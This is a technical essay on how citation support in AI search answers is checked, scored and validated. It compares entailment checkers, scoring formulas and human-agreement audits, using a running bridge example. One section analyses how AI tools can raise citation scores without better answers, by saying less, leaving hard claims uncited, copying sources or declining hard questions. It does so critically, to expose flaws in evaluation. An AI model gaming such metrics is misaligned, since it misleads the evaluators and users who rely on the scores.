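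A yes-or-no verdict can hide disagreement between sources. If page 2 had dated the bridge's opening to 1932, the cited pages would disagree. The audit's judge would label the claim "ambiguous" and count it as unsupported, even though page 1 fully supports it. A checker that keeps the best score would count it as supported. Knowing that the pages disagree would be more useful to a reader than either verdict. Eswaran and colleagues treat such disagreement as a separate problem, because a model can report a source accurately and still have relied on the wrong one.

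The labels "attributable", "extrapolatory" and "contradictory" come from AttrScore, a checker from 2023. They have no place for pages that disagree with each other.

CiteEval, a framework from 2025, has raters grade a statement's citations from 1 to 5. They consider the question, the rest of the answer and everything the system retrieved, as well as the cited pages. A citation can therefore get a lower grade because the system retrieved a better source and didn't cite it, which a yes-or-no check of the cited pages alone would miss. However, a grade of 3 doesn't show what is wrong with a citation, and the method requires the retrieved material, which outside auditors of commercial tools rarely have.

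Sarkar and colleagues propose a set of support relations that would add detail about claims that pass. For example, one system they tested repeated the exact revenue figure of $847.2 million from the company report, while another gave the revenue as over $847 million. The report supports both answers, but the second rounds the figure. Sarkar and colleagues worry that a plain "supported" label discourages readers from asking how a source supports a claim.

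The set of relations doesn't exist yet. The plan is to collect possible relations from linguistics and philosophy, then keep only those that trained annotators can tell apart and that matter to readers. One risk is that the number of categories could grow without limit, because almost any inference depends on some unstated assumption.

A simple verdict is probably better for measuring an AI tool overall, but the reason for the verdict is more useful to a reader deciding which sentence to check. The five labels are a workable compromise, because a researcher can merge them later but can't recover distinctions that the checker never recorded.

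### Claims that need more than one page

MiniCheck and similar models normally read a claim against one document at a time. Tang and colleagues express the rule as follows:

supported if max(M(D₁, c), M(D₂, c), …) = 1

Here c is the claim, each D is a document, and M is the model's verdict, which is 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported. The claim passes if at least one document supports all of it.

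The second sentence of the Harrow Bridge answer fails this test because M is 0 for both page 3 and page 4, although each of the sentence's two atomic claims would pass if checked separately.

Splitting a claim into separate facts isn't always worth the extra checks. Tang and colleagues compared whole sentences with split ones and found almost no change in GPT-4's accuracy, though the average claim broke into two to four facts that each needed checking. They conclude that developers shouldn't split claims until there is a clear benefit. But a single document could settle each claim in their test data. Splitting helps most when a model must combine evidence from several documents, which they acknowledge their benchmark doesn't require.

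Some claims need two pages even after splitting. Suppose the answer added that the Harrow Bridge is 60 metres longer than the Dunmore Bridge, and cited page 3 for the first length and a fifth page for the second. This is a single fact, so it can't be split further. Neither page supports it alone, but a reader with both pages can confirm it by subtracting 352 from 412. A checker that reads one page at a time will always reject the claim if it judges each page correctly.

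The solution is to put the text of both pages into one input, as ALCE does with its short passages and Xu and colleagues do with whole pages. Tang and colleagues note that their method could be extended in this way. When the pages are too long to fit, the program has to choose passages first, for example by ranking them by similarity to the claim and keeping the top few from each page. If the ranking leaves out a relevant passage, the program may wrongly conclude that the evidence is missing. For example, the passage that gives the Dunmore Bridge's length might never mention the Harrow Bridge, so it might rank low for a claim that is mainly about the Harrow.

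Reading the pages together may also introduce errors, because the judge may combine a fact about one bridge with a fact about another. Sarkar and colleagues leave open whether support should relate a statement to one excerpt, a set of excerpts, or a structured record of where the excerpts agree and conflict. Until researchers settle this, a study should at least report whether its checker read the pages separately or together.

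### The leading checkers in 2026

The LLM-AggreFact leaderboard is the usual place to compare checkers. It began with the MiniCheck paper and tests whether a checker can tell if documents support a statement. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* calls this "grounded factuality". The data now come from 11 collections of claims that people labeled by checking them against documents.

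Successors to MiniCheck did well there for a time. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* still describes the model of that name as the leader and gives a response time of about a fifth of a second on one graphics processor, but newer systems had overtaken it by 15 November 2026. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the top five were all "decision models": Nimble from Bespoke Labs, Clef from Cloudflare, Decider from Perplexity, Jev from TypeSafe, and d1-ultra from Liquid AI. Only about one point separated them, so their order means little.

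A decision model takes a question with a fixed set of possible answers and returns a probability for each instead of writing text. To check a citation, a developer could supply the text of page 1 and ask whether it supports the claim that the Harrow Bridge opened in 1931, with "yes" and "no" as the options. The output resembles an entailment classifier's, but the developer can ask the same model other questions, such as whether the page contradicts the claim or mentions the bridge at all. Like MiniCheck, a decision model doesn't output an explanation.

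Hobbs and Hinson's own system, GauntletScore, combines two decision models with a general language model. They are founders of the company that sells it, and they report an average slightly above the best on the leaderboard, a difference too small to be meaningful. The system is interesting mainly because it keeps a record of how it reached each verdict. It works in stages:

1. A fast model identifies the type of claim and the parts that need checking.
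2. The system asks the two decision models about each part. Each question has a fixed set of answers.
3. It saves every answer, along with the model that gave it and the source.
4. It combines the answers into a probability, starting from even odds.
5. Unless both decision models find the claim supported with high confidence, the system consults the general language model. If the models disagree, a weighted vote decides.

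The fourth stage uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds that a source supports a claim by a number representing the strength of each new piece of evidence. If the odds start at 1:1 and two answers each multiply them by four, they rise to 4:1 and then 16:1, a probability of about 94 percent. These numbers are invented because Hobbs and Hinson keep the real ones secret. Their system limits how far a single answer can move the odds and counts evidence from the same origin only once. It treats a claim with several parts as supported only if every part is supported.

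The system counts a source as contradicting a claim only if two models agree that it does. For example, an answer might claim that the Harrow Bridge was the longest in the country when the source calls it "one of the longest." One model might judge this a contradiction, while another might judge that the source neither supports nor contradicts the claim. The contradiction would then not count, though the claim could still fail for lack of support. Hobbs and Hinson accept that this rule lets through more unsupported claims than their strictest model would alone, because it also rejects fewer supported ones. Rejecting supported claims would waste reviewers' time and teach people to ignore the checker.

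Their results also bear on the dispute about splitting. On news articles with summaries of several sentences, the system correctly judged 15 summaries that one of the decision models had misjudged on its own. In eight of these, it succeeded because it read the summary one sentence at a time and found a single wrong detail. This is compatible with the findings of Tang and colleagues, who tested mostly single sentences. Splitting seems to be more useful when the text being checked is longer.

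A simpler rule that compares the numbers in the claim with those in the source did less well. It rejected 107 claims that human annotators had marked as supported and caught only 29 unsupported ones. Hobbs and Hinson don't explain the wrong rejections, but such a rule can easily fail on rounded or calculated figures, such as the 60 metres between the two bridges.

Using several models costs more than using one, and the general language model had to process about four claims in five. Hobbs and Hinson describe another team's attempt to save money by passing a claim from a decision model to a larger one only when the decision model's confidence was low. That team found that the savings depended on how many claims it passed on, and that the confidence scores did little to identify the right claims to pass on.

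## Turning verdicts into scores

A checker can return hundreds of verdicts for one long answer. To compare AI tools, researchers reduce the verdicts to a few percentages. They have to decide what to count, and two reasonable choices can give very different percentages for the same answer.

### Recall, precision and F1

The two usual scores are citation recall and citation precision, which Liu and colleagues calculate as follows:

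recall = fully supported statements ÷ statements that need evidence

precision = (T_fs + T_ps) ÷ N

N is the number of citations in the answer, and T_fs is the number that fully support their statement. T_ps is the number that support only part of their statement, included only if the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone.

All four sentences in the Harrow Bridge answer need evidence. Sentences 1 and 2 have full support, so recall is 2/4, or 50 percent. The answer has five citations, because it cites page 1 twice:

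| Citation | How much of the sentence the page supports | Counts toward precision? |
|---|---|---|
| Page 1, on sentence 1 | All of it | Yes, in T_fs |
| Page 2, on sentence 1 | None | No |
| Page 3, on sentence 2 | The length only | Yes, in T_ps |
| Page 4, on sentence 2 | The traffic only | Yes, in T_ps |
| Page 1, on sentence 3 | Part at most | No |

Precision is therefore (1 + 2) ÷ 5, or 60 percent. Pages 3 and 4 count because each contributes a fact the sentence needs. Page 1 doesn't count for sentence 3. An annotator might accept "one of the longest" as partial support for "the longest", but the sentence has no other citation to supply the rest.

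F1 combines the two scores by taking their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For the Harrow Bridge answer, F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 1.1, or 54.5 percent. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. An answer with 100 percent recall and 10 percent precision has an ordinary average of 55 percent but an F1 of only 18 percent. F1 doesn't show which of the two scores is low, so an answer with 60 percent recall and 50 percent precision would also get 54.5 percent.

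Some researchers use the same names for other quantities. *ResearchQA*, a set of test questions about scientific papers, originally defined citation recall as the share of expected references that the model cited. Suppose a question needs one passage from a paper's methods section and any one of three equally good passages from its results. A model that cites the methods passage and one results passage has cited everything necessary, but it scores only 50 percent because it matches two of the four expected references. *ResearchQA* (2026) replaced this score with one that requires a valid passage from every necessary section.

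### Counting without human graders

Liu and colleagues paid people to make these judgments. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated them for the ALCE benchmark. A statement scores 1 for recall if it has at least one citation and the joined passages pass the entailment check. Precision is harder, because the classifier answers only yes or no and can't recognize partial support. ALCE replaces that grade with a removal test:

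1. If the statement failed the recall check, none of its citations count.
2. If a passage supports the statement alone, its citation counts.
3. Otherwise, the program removes the passage and checks the remaining ones. If they still support the statement, the citation was redundant and doesn't count. If they no longer do, it counts.

Removing page 2 from sentence 1 changes nothing, so that citation fails. Removing page 3 from sentence 2 leaves no source for the length, so that citation passes. The citation to page 4 also passes. The result is again 60 percent.

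The two methods differ when pages overlap. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their test can reject a citation that supports only part of a statement if other passages support the same part. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, therefore count a citation if it supports the statement alone, or if adding it to other citations that are insufficient on their own completes the support. The table shows the precision the Harrow Bridge answer would have if sentence 2 also cited a fifth page.

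| What the fifth page contains | Liu and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Qian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fifth page | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| The length only | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| The length and the traffic | 33% | 33% | 67% |

In the last row, the system has added the best possible source for sentence 2, which a reader would hardly think makes the answer worse. But precision falls by almost half under two of the three rules, because pages 3 and 4 no longer count once one page covers the whole sentence.

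The choice of rule also affects scores on real data. Qian and colleagues scored GPT-3.5's answers to questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Precision was 25 percent under ALCE's rule and 47 percent under their own. They don't claim that their rule is always better, since some readers want a short list of sources and others want a complete one.

Half credit is another option. *MAVIS* (2025), a benchmark for questions about images, gives a sentence 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. If page 1 partly supports sentence 3, recall for the Harrow Bridge answer rises to 2.5 ÷ 4, or 62.5 percent. But *MAVIS* grades each citation separately for precision, so pages 3 and 4 get half a point each even though together they fully support their sentence.

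### What to do with sentences that have no citation

Liu and colleagues count any uncited statement about the world against recall. Qian and colleagues thought this too strict for commonsense remarks and transitions such as "Next, I will answer the question from the following aspects", so they leave out an uncited statement if none of the retrieved passages supports it. This removes the transitions from the count, but it also removes invented facts. If the search returned only the four Harrow Bridge pages, sentence 4 would be left out and recall would rise from 50 to 67 percent. If one of the pages had given the daily traffic, sentence 4 would stay in the count and lower the score. The rule penalizes a system for failing to cite evidence it had, but not for making a claim without any evidence.

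*CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports results in two ways. "Full" scoring penalizes missing citations on statements that need them. "Cited" scoring ignores statements without citations, on the grounds that users of commercial search tools see only the cited sources and may pay most attention to the sentences with citations. The paper also objects to entailment scores because they overlook better sources that the system retrieved but didn't cite, and because they give no credit to a page that supports half of a statement, even when no better page exists and citing it helps the reader.

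To test this objection, they had people rate the citations in 1,000 answers. The correlation with the ratings for whole answers was only 0.22 for ALCE-style recall and 0.17 for precision, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Most individual ratings were the top mark, which leaves little variation to detect, but their own method reached 0.67 on the same answers. It had an advantage because it follows the same criteria as the human raters, including redundancy and credibility.

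### Scores for research reports

Long reports have more ways to go wrong than recall and precision can capture. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, turned complaints from a study of people using AI search into eight scores. Their program builds two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each source the system listed. One grid records which sources each statement cites, and the other records which sources support it. Most of the scores come from comparing the grids:

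- **Citation accuracy** is the share of citations whose source supports the statement.
- **Citation thoroughness** is the share of all supporting statement-source pairs that the answer cites.
- **Unsupported statements** is the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports, whether or not the answer cites it there.
- **Source necessity** is the smallest number of sources that would still cover every supported statement, divided by the number listed.
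- **Uncited sources** is the share of listed sources that the answer never cites. The printed formula gives the opposite share, but the worked example makes the intention clear.

The other three cover the text itself. One is the share of statements that are relevant to the question. The remaining two apply only to debate questions. An answer is one-sided unless it includes arguments both for and against, and it is overconfident if it is one-sided and a language model gives its tone the highest confidence rating.

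Measuring both unsupported statements and citation accuracy separates two problems that recall alone can't. If a system finds the right pages but attaches them to the wrong sentences, few statements will be unsupported but citation accuracy will be low. If its pages don't contain the evidence, both scores will be bad.

But the support grid records each source's support separately. If only full support counts as a "yes", neither page 3 nor page 4 supports sentence 2. Citation accuracy for the Harrow Bridge answer is then 1/5, or 20 percent, compared with 60 percent for Liu and colleagues' precision, and three of the four statements count as unsupported. If partial support of this kind also counts as a "yes", accuracy rises to 60 percent and two statements are unsupported.

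Thoroughness and necessity can also conflict. Suppose page 4 also gave 1931 as the opening date. Citing page 4 on sentence 1 would raise thoroughness, but necessity would be higher if the system had never listed a second page for the same fact. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues set minimum levels for acceptable performance, such as 90 percent for accuracy and 50 percent for thoroughness. They based these levels on what people told them in the earlier study and expect them to change.

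### Raising a score without improving the answer

Liu and colleagues note that an answer citing every page on the internet for each statement would have high recall. Precision is meant to penalize such answers. If every sentence in the Harrow Bridge answer cited all four pages, only 3 of the 16 citations would count, and F1 would fall to 27 percent. Thoroughness alone doesn't penalize excess citations, because an answer that links every sentence to every listed source can't miss a supporting one. Its thoroughness is 100 percent as long as at least one source supports at least one sentence.

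Precision and recall together don't prevent a system from saying less. Without sentences 3 and 4, the Harrow Bridge answer has 100 percent recall, 75 percent precision and an F1 of 86 percent, but the reader loses the true figure of 9,000 vehicles a day. If the answer shrinks to "It opened in 1931" with a link to page 1, all three scores are 100 percent, even though the bridge opened in 1932.

A system can also cite only the sentences that are easy to support. If it removes the link from sentence 3, recall stays at 50 percent, precision rises to 75 percent and F1 rises to 60 percent. The claim that the bridge was the longest in the country stays in the answer, but the reader loses the link to the page that casts doubt on it. A "cited" score, which ignores uncited sentences, would rise from 2 out of 3 to 2 out of 2.

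Copying source text raises citation scores even more. Gao and colleagues tested a system that returned the first two sentences of the top search result and cited that result. Its citation recall and precision were both 98.7 percent, compared with 73.6 percent recall for ChatGPT's ordinary answers. But the copied sentences contained only 18.9 percent of the short answers expected in a complete response, while ChatGPT's answers contained 40.4 percent. ALCE reports correctness and fluency alongside the citation scores to expose such shortcuts. Liu and colleagues saw a similar effect in Bing Chat, a commercial product. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied passages about biological evolution, so its citations were accurate but its answer was of little use.

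Choosing answers by their score can also inflate that score. In one ALCE experiment, ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question and the program kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On one set of questions, automatic recall rose by 8.6 points, but human-judged recall rose by only 4.6. On another set, automatic recall rose by 10.2 points and human-judged recall by 8.9.

Finally, a tool can raise its score by declining hard questions if the evaluator leaves them out of the average. Suppose a tool has 90 percent recall on 50 easy questions and 30 percent on 50 hard ones, for an average of 60 percent. If it declines all the hard ones, its average rises to 90 percent. Liu and colleagues found that NeevaAI, one of the four systems they tested, declined 22.7 percent of the questions, while the others each declined fewer than 0.5 percent. They didn't find that systems that declined more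 scored better, but they warn that declined questions make the systems difficult to compare directly.

Counting every refusal as a failure would be unfair too, since declining is the right response when the sources contain no answer. The scoring rule for refusals can affect results more than the systems' behavior does. When *ResearchQA* changed its rule to require only that any passage cited in a refusal appear in the paper, the share of correct refusals rose by about 65 points, even though the systems' responses were the same.

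The method of averaging affects the result. If 90 of 100 sentences in a report have full support and 1 of 4 in a short answer does, pooling the sentences gives 87.5 percent, while averaging the two answers' scores gives 57.5 percent. Pooling suits someone who wants to know about a typical sentence, but it hides how poorly supported the short answer is.

### Which score to use

Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, argue that a single score for an answer hides failures that need different remedies. They work for the organization that develops the system they describe, but the arithmetic above gives independent reasons to agree. They also mention a failure that none of these scores detects, in which an answer cites the right passage and someone later overwrites the document. For the questions that the scores can help with, the choice depends on who is asking:

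| Who is asking | Question | Score to use | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| System builder | Did the search find evidence for what the model wrote? | Unsupported statements, checked against all listed sources | Whether the links lead to that evidence |
| System builder | Does the model put the right link on each sentence? | Citation precision or citation accuracy | Sentences with no link |
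| Auditor | How much of an answer can a reader verify from its links? | Citation recall, with uncited claims included | Whether the sources are right |
| Auditor | Does the tool get good scores by avoiding hard questions? | Share of questions answered, next to recall and precision | Whether each refusal was justified |
| Person grading answers | Which of two answers has better citations? | Recall and precision, shown separately | Which answer is more useful |
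| Person grading answers | Which of two answers is better overall? | Separate grades for correctness and usefulness, next to the citation scores | How much weight each grade deserves |

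## Measuring how often the checker is wrong

A checker that accepts unsupported claims makes an AI tool's score too high, and one that rejects supported claims makes it too low. To find out how often each mistake happens, researchers compare a sample of the checker's verdicts with labels from people who have read the sources.

### Comparing verdicts with human labels

Usually two people label each sampled claim without seeing each other's answers. They settle disagreements by discussion or ask a third person to decide, and the final label is treated as correct. Researchers also report how often the two people agreed at first, because labels that careful readers can't agree on make a poor test of the checker.

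The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Suppose two annotators each accept 90 of 100 claims and reject 10, and they give the same label to 88 claims. Two people who accepted 90 percent of claims at random would already agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent. The formula compares the two figures:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

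Here it is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33, which is much less impressive than 88 percent.

Researchers can then use the labels to sort the checker's verdicts into a table. In this invented example, the sources do not support 80 of the 1,000 claims.

| Checker's verdict | Sources don't support the claim | Sources support the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 64 | 46 | 110 |
| Supported | 16 | 874 | 890 |
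| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of unsupported claims that the checker catches, here 64 of 80, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of supported claims that it accepts, here 874 of 920, or 95 percent. Overall accuracy is less informative. The checker judges 938 of the 1,000 claims correctly, but a program that accepted every claim would judge 920 correctly.

A "supported" verdict from this checker is much more reliable than an "unsupported" one. The checker is right in 874 of the 890 cases where it accepts a claim (98 percent), but in only 64 of the 110 where it rejects one (58 percent). Supported claims are so common that wrongly rejecting even 5 percent of them produces many false alarms. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports a similar gap from a human audit of 300 claims. Where two annotators gave a claim the same label, they confirmed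 97 percent of the "supported" verdicts from VeriScore, a method that checks claims against web evidence, but only 65 percent of the "unsupported" ones.

### Results on benchmarks

Benchmarks provide claims that people have already labeled, so researchers can test many checkers on the same examples. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was about 85 percent accurate when checking answers from Microsoft's Bing search. The paper warns that this figure may be inflated because GPT-4 also powered the search tool that wrote those answers.

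*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combines seven existing datasets, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims in each test set. It scores models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. After further training on 13,322 examples from four of the datasets, GPT-3.5 scored about 78 percent on test questions from those four and about 82 percent on the other three. GPT-4, given only instructions, scored 73 and 79 percent even when it reasoned step by step.

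Because the test sets are balanced, the published error counts give sensitivity and specificity. Li and colleagues treat "supported" as the positive result, so their "false positive" is an unsupported claim that the checker accepted. Averaged over the four datasets, the trained GPT-3.5 caught about 80 percent of the unsupported claims and accepted about 76 percent of the supported ones. Results varied widely. On ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions written by experts, GPT-4 accepted more than half of the unsupported claims.

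Better instructions helped little. When Li and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to be stricter, it mostly made fewer errors of one kind and more of the other. Adding the user's question to the input didn't help either, because the model sometimes rejected a supported claim for not answering the question.

These models are now old, but newer ones still have trouble with the same material. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 on 160 AttributionBench items. The two models agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.83) but only moderately with the human labels (about 0.47). Their accuracy was 93 and 88 percent on AttributedQA, which has short factual claims, but 58 and 63 percent on ExpertQA.

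One explanation is that the models share blind spots. Another is that some of the human labels are wrong. Li and colleagues found that about 27 percent of the errors they examined arose because annotators had seen more than the model, usually the whole web page instead of an extract. ExpertQA is also hard for every kind of checker, so low scores on it can't show whether the model or the label is wrong.

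Ding and colleagues also tested eight cheaper scorers and measured each with AUROC, the probability that a scorer ranks a random supported claim above a random unsupported one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. One entailment classifier scored 0.90 on AttributedQA but 0.53 on LFQA, a set of long answers. BERTScore, which only measures how similar two texts are, scored 0.69 on AttributedQA and 0.91 on LFQA. MiniCheck was the most consistent, at 0.88 and 0.85, though it wasn't always the best. A developer who picks a checker by its result on one dataset could find that it does little better than chance on another.

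In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) built a harder test for research reports. They generated reports on 25 topics, deliberately put errors into about 60 percent of the claims, and obtained 624 claim-citation pairs. Six language models labeled the pairs, and a human reviewer checked every label and settled the models' disagreements. The sources supported only 18 percent of the claims.

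On this test, eight judges reached kappas of 0.58 to 0.70 against the final labels. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score but cost about 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The confidence intervals for all eight judges' F1 scores overlapped. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) also found only a small gain from a more powerful model, with an F1 of 73.1 for Gemini 3 Pro and 72.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

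Leung and colleagues' labels may make the judges look more accurate than they are, because the human reviewer started from the verdicts of similar models, and two of the eight judges had helped to produce those verdicts. More usefully, they found that some judges were lenient and others strict, even when their F1 scores were similar. They suggest reporting "pass-rate drift", the share of claims a judge accepts minus the share it should accept. The checker in the table of 1,000 claims accepts 890 when it should accept 920, so its drift is −3 points.

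### How far people agree with each other

The largest comparison of human and machine verdicts comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) covers answers from 45 systems to 36 questions. Human judges and GPT-4o rated whether the first passage cited for each sentence supported it fully, partly or not at all.

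Human judges working from scratch agreed with GPT-4o on 56 percent of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs. The human judges were much stricter, choosing "no support" for 35 percent of the pairs, while GPT-4o chose it for 18 percent. An audit that counted only "no support" as a failure would therefore report about half the failure rate if it used GPT-4o instead of human judges. If "partial support" also counts as a failure, the published counts imply that GPT-4o caught about 73 percent of the failures the human judges found and accepted about 74 percent of the sentences they accepted.

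In another part of the study, the human judges saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72 percent. Some of the increase may come from the label helping judges notice things they would have missed, but people also tend to go along with an answer they have already seen. The two parts used different questions, so the cause is harder to identify.

Thakur and colleagues then asked another person to label 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the original judge had disagreed. Among the pairs from the first part, this person sided with GPT-4o 51 percent of the time and with the original judge 31 percent of the time. Thakur and colleagues conclude that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative to people. But the original judges marked 47 percent of these difficult pairs as "no support", while GPT-4o marked about half as "partial support" and the new person marked half as "full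 support". The judges seem to have disagreed more because they had different standards for support than because some read more carefully than others.

Human judges and GPT-4o agreed much more on the ranking of the 45 systems than on individual verdicts. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was above 0.79. An LLM judge may therefore be good enough to show which tool cites better, even if it isn't accurate enough to measure how often each one fails.

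TREC has since used LLM verdicts to fill in missing judgments. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes an evaluation in which GPT-5 Mini supplied 7,961 of the 25,032 citation judgments needed. The organizers wanted the model to be more accurate, but its accuracy was similar to the agreement they found when they checked a small sample by hand.

### The validation of the AI Overviews audit

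Xu and colleagues tested the judge behind their figure of 11.0 percent unsupported claims by having two annotators relabel a sample of 100 verdicts, 20 for each of the judge's five labels. The annotators agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.94), and after they resolved their differences, their labels matched 98 of the judge's verdicts. One "clear" and one "vague" verdict were wrong. Weighted by how common each label is in the audit, the judge's accuracy is 95.6 percent.

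Drawing 20 verdicts per label gives the rare labels enough attention, but it leaves very few checks on "clear", which covers 84.6 percent of all claims. One error in 20 is 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.1 to 25 percent. If all such errors were failures that the judge missed, the unsupported rate would look like this:

- at 5 percent, 4.2 points higher, or about 15 percent;
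- at 25 percent, 21 points higher, or about 32 percent.

The higher figure is very unlikely, but a sample of 20 can't rule it out. Even at 15 percent, the judge would have caught only about 72 percent of the unsupported claims, despite matching people on 98 of 100 verdicts.

Xu and colleagues write that both wrong labels were too generous, but they don't report the corrected labels. The "clear" error was a missed failure only if the annotators changed it to a label stricter than "vague", because "clear" and "vague" both count as supported. The "vague" error was probably a missed failure, since every stricter label is a failure, but "vague" is so rare that a 5 percent error rate there adds only 0.2 points to the unsupported rate.

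The judge made no mistakes in the 60 verdicts that counted as failures. When these are pooled as one group, up to about 6 percent of such verdicts could still be false alarms, which would lower the 11.0 percent by less than a percentage point.

However, the annotators saw only the references that the judge had matched to each claim. They could tell whether the judge had interpreted that evidence correctly, but not whether it had missed a passage on another cited page. Such a passage might support a claim marked "omitted" or contradict one marked "clear". The 98 matches therefore don't measure how well the judge searches a long set of pages.

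### Correcting the rate

If researchers know a checker's sensitivity and specificity, they can estimate the true rate of unsupported claims from the rate it reports. Epidemiologists use the same method to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The observed rate has two parts, the unsupported claims that the checker catches and the supported claims that it wrongly rejects:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

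Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The checker in the table reported 110 of the 1,000 claims as unsupported, or 11 percent. With a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, the true rate is (0.11 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 8.0 percent, which matches the 80 unsupported claims in the table. A checker with a sensitivity of 70 percent and a specificity of 99 percent could also report 11 percent, but the true rate would then be 14.5 percent. Without the checker's sensitivity and specificity, readers can't tell whether a published unsupported rate is too high or too low.

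The correction works only if the checker's error rates were measured on claims similar to those in the audit. On AttributionBench, GPT-3.5 had a specificity of about 76 percent, so it would reject about 24 percent of claims even if the sources supported all of them. Xu and colleagues' judge rejected only 11 percent of claims in AI Overviews, so its specificity there must be much higher. Applying the AttributionBench figures to that audit would give a negative rate of unsupported claims.

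The checker's errors also shrink the differences between AI tools. Suppose one tool has a true unsupported rate of 8 percent and another has 16 percent. A checker with 80 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity would report 11 and 17 percent. The order is right, but the second tool's rate no longer looks twice as high. The order can also change if the checker is more accurate on one tool's answers than on the other's, for example because one tool writes shorter sentences.

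The formula corrects the total but can't identify which verdicts are wrong. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) takes a similar approach to judges that disagree. It ties its measurements to reference labels and puts limits on the remaining error, rather than looking for a better judge.

### Where the errors come from

Li and colleagues read 321 cases in which GPT-3.5 gave the wrong verdict, and they attributed 66 percent to missed detail. In one, the source describes a man who "fell out of favor with the regime", and the claim calls him a traitor. The model accepted the claim because both texts describe a former party leader whose position changed. When the model wrongly accepted a claim, it usually overlooked a detail in the claim or made an inference the source didn't justify. When it wrongly rejected one, it usually misread the source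 or failed to draw an easy conclusion from it.

Thakur and colleagues describe similar mistakes by GPT-4o, such as confusing police with security specialists, overlooking information at the end of a sentence, and choosing "partial support" because the passage was on the same theme. Human judges instead missed facts in the middle or at the end of a passage, and they sometimes accepted a sentence that the passage didn't support, perhaps because they already believed it.

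| Source of error | Unsupported claim accepted | Supported claim rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | The page gives 352 metres for the Dunmore Bridge, and the checker accepts it as the Harrow Bridge's length. | The answer rounds 412 metres to "over 400", and the checker looks for an exact match. |
| Dates | The page gives 1931 as the year construction began, and the checker accepts it as the opening date. | The page gives the opening as "two years after the town hall", and the checker doesn't do the sum. |
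| Qualifiers | The checker overlooks "one of" in "one of the longest". | The checker rejects a fair paraphrase because a cautious word such as "about" is missing. |
| Long pages | The checker finds support near the top and misses a correction further down. | The evidence comes after the point where the software cut the page. |
| Several sources | The checker combines facts about two different bridges. | The checker reads each page separately, though the claim needs both. |

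Dates can cause trouble even for researchers who study these errors. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an article says that by 2026 Ireland will not have played in the World Cup finals since a match "24 years earlier", and the claim is that Ireland last qualified in 2002. GPT-3.5 calculated 1994 and rejected the claim. Li and colleagues classify this as a problem with the label because they think the extract is insufficient. But 24 years before 2026 is 2002, so the original annotators seem to have been right.

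Page length can affect a checker's results because some of the text may be dropped before the checker reads it. In an internal test by Ozturk and Aydiner, the software that assembled the model's input had dropped the text containing the answer in 118 of 221 selected cases. But length doesn't explain all errors. When Ding and colleagues doubled the amount of text that the failing entailment classifier could read on LFQA, its score stayed at about 0.53.

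Checking one claim at a time may miss problems in answers that draw on many sources. Eswaran and colleagues identified seven types of error in long cryptocurrency analyses that neither their citation check nor their LLM judge reliably detected. After they revised the judge's instructions, it could identify critical failures, but its exact scores still didn't match those of human annotators.

### A validation procedure

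A researcher who wants to report an unsupported rate can validate the checker as follows:

1. Run the checker and save its verdicts with the full text of the cited pages, so that annotators read the same version.
2. Draw one random sample from the claims it accepted and another from the claims it rejected. Don't reuse claims that helped to adjust the prompt. The verdicts that Onweller and colleagues reviewed to adjust their judge, for example, couldn't also serve as a fair test of it.
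3. Give two annotators each claim, the rest of the answer and every cited page, but hide the checker's verdict. TREC's rise from 56 to 72 percent agreement is a good reason to hide it.
4. Calculate kappa before the annotators discuss their disagreements, then settle the final labels.
5. Estimate the true rate from the two samples:

true rate = (share rejected × share of rejections confirmed) + (share accepted × share of acceptances overturned)

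If the checker rejects 11 percent of claims, and annotators confirm 90 percent of the rejections and overturn 3 percent of the acceptances, the share of claims that should be rejected is 0.11 × 0.90 + 0.89 × 0.03, or 12.6 percent. The checker's sensitivity is then about 79 percent and its specificity about 99 percent.

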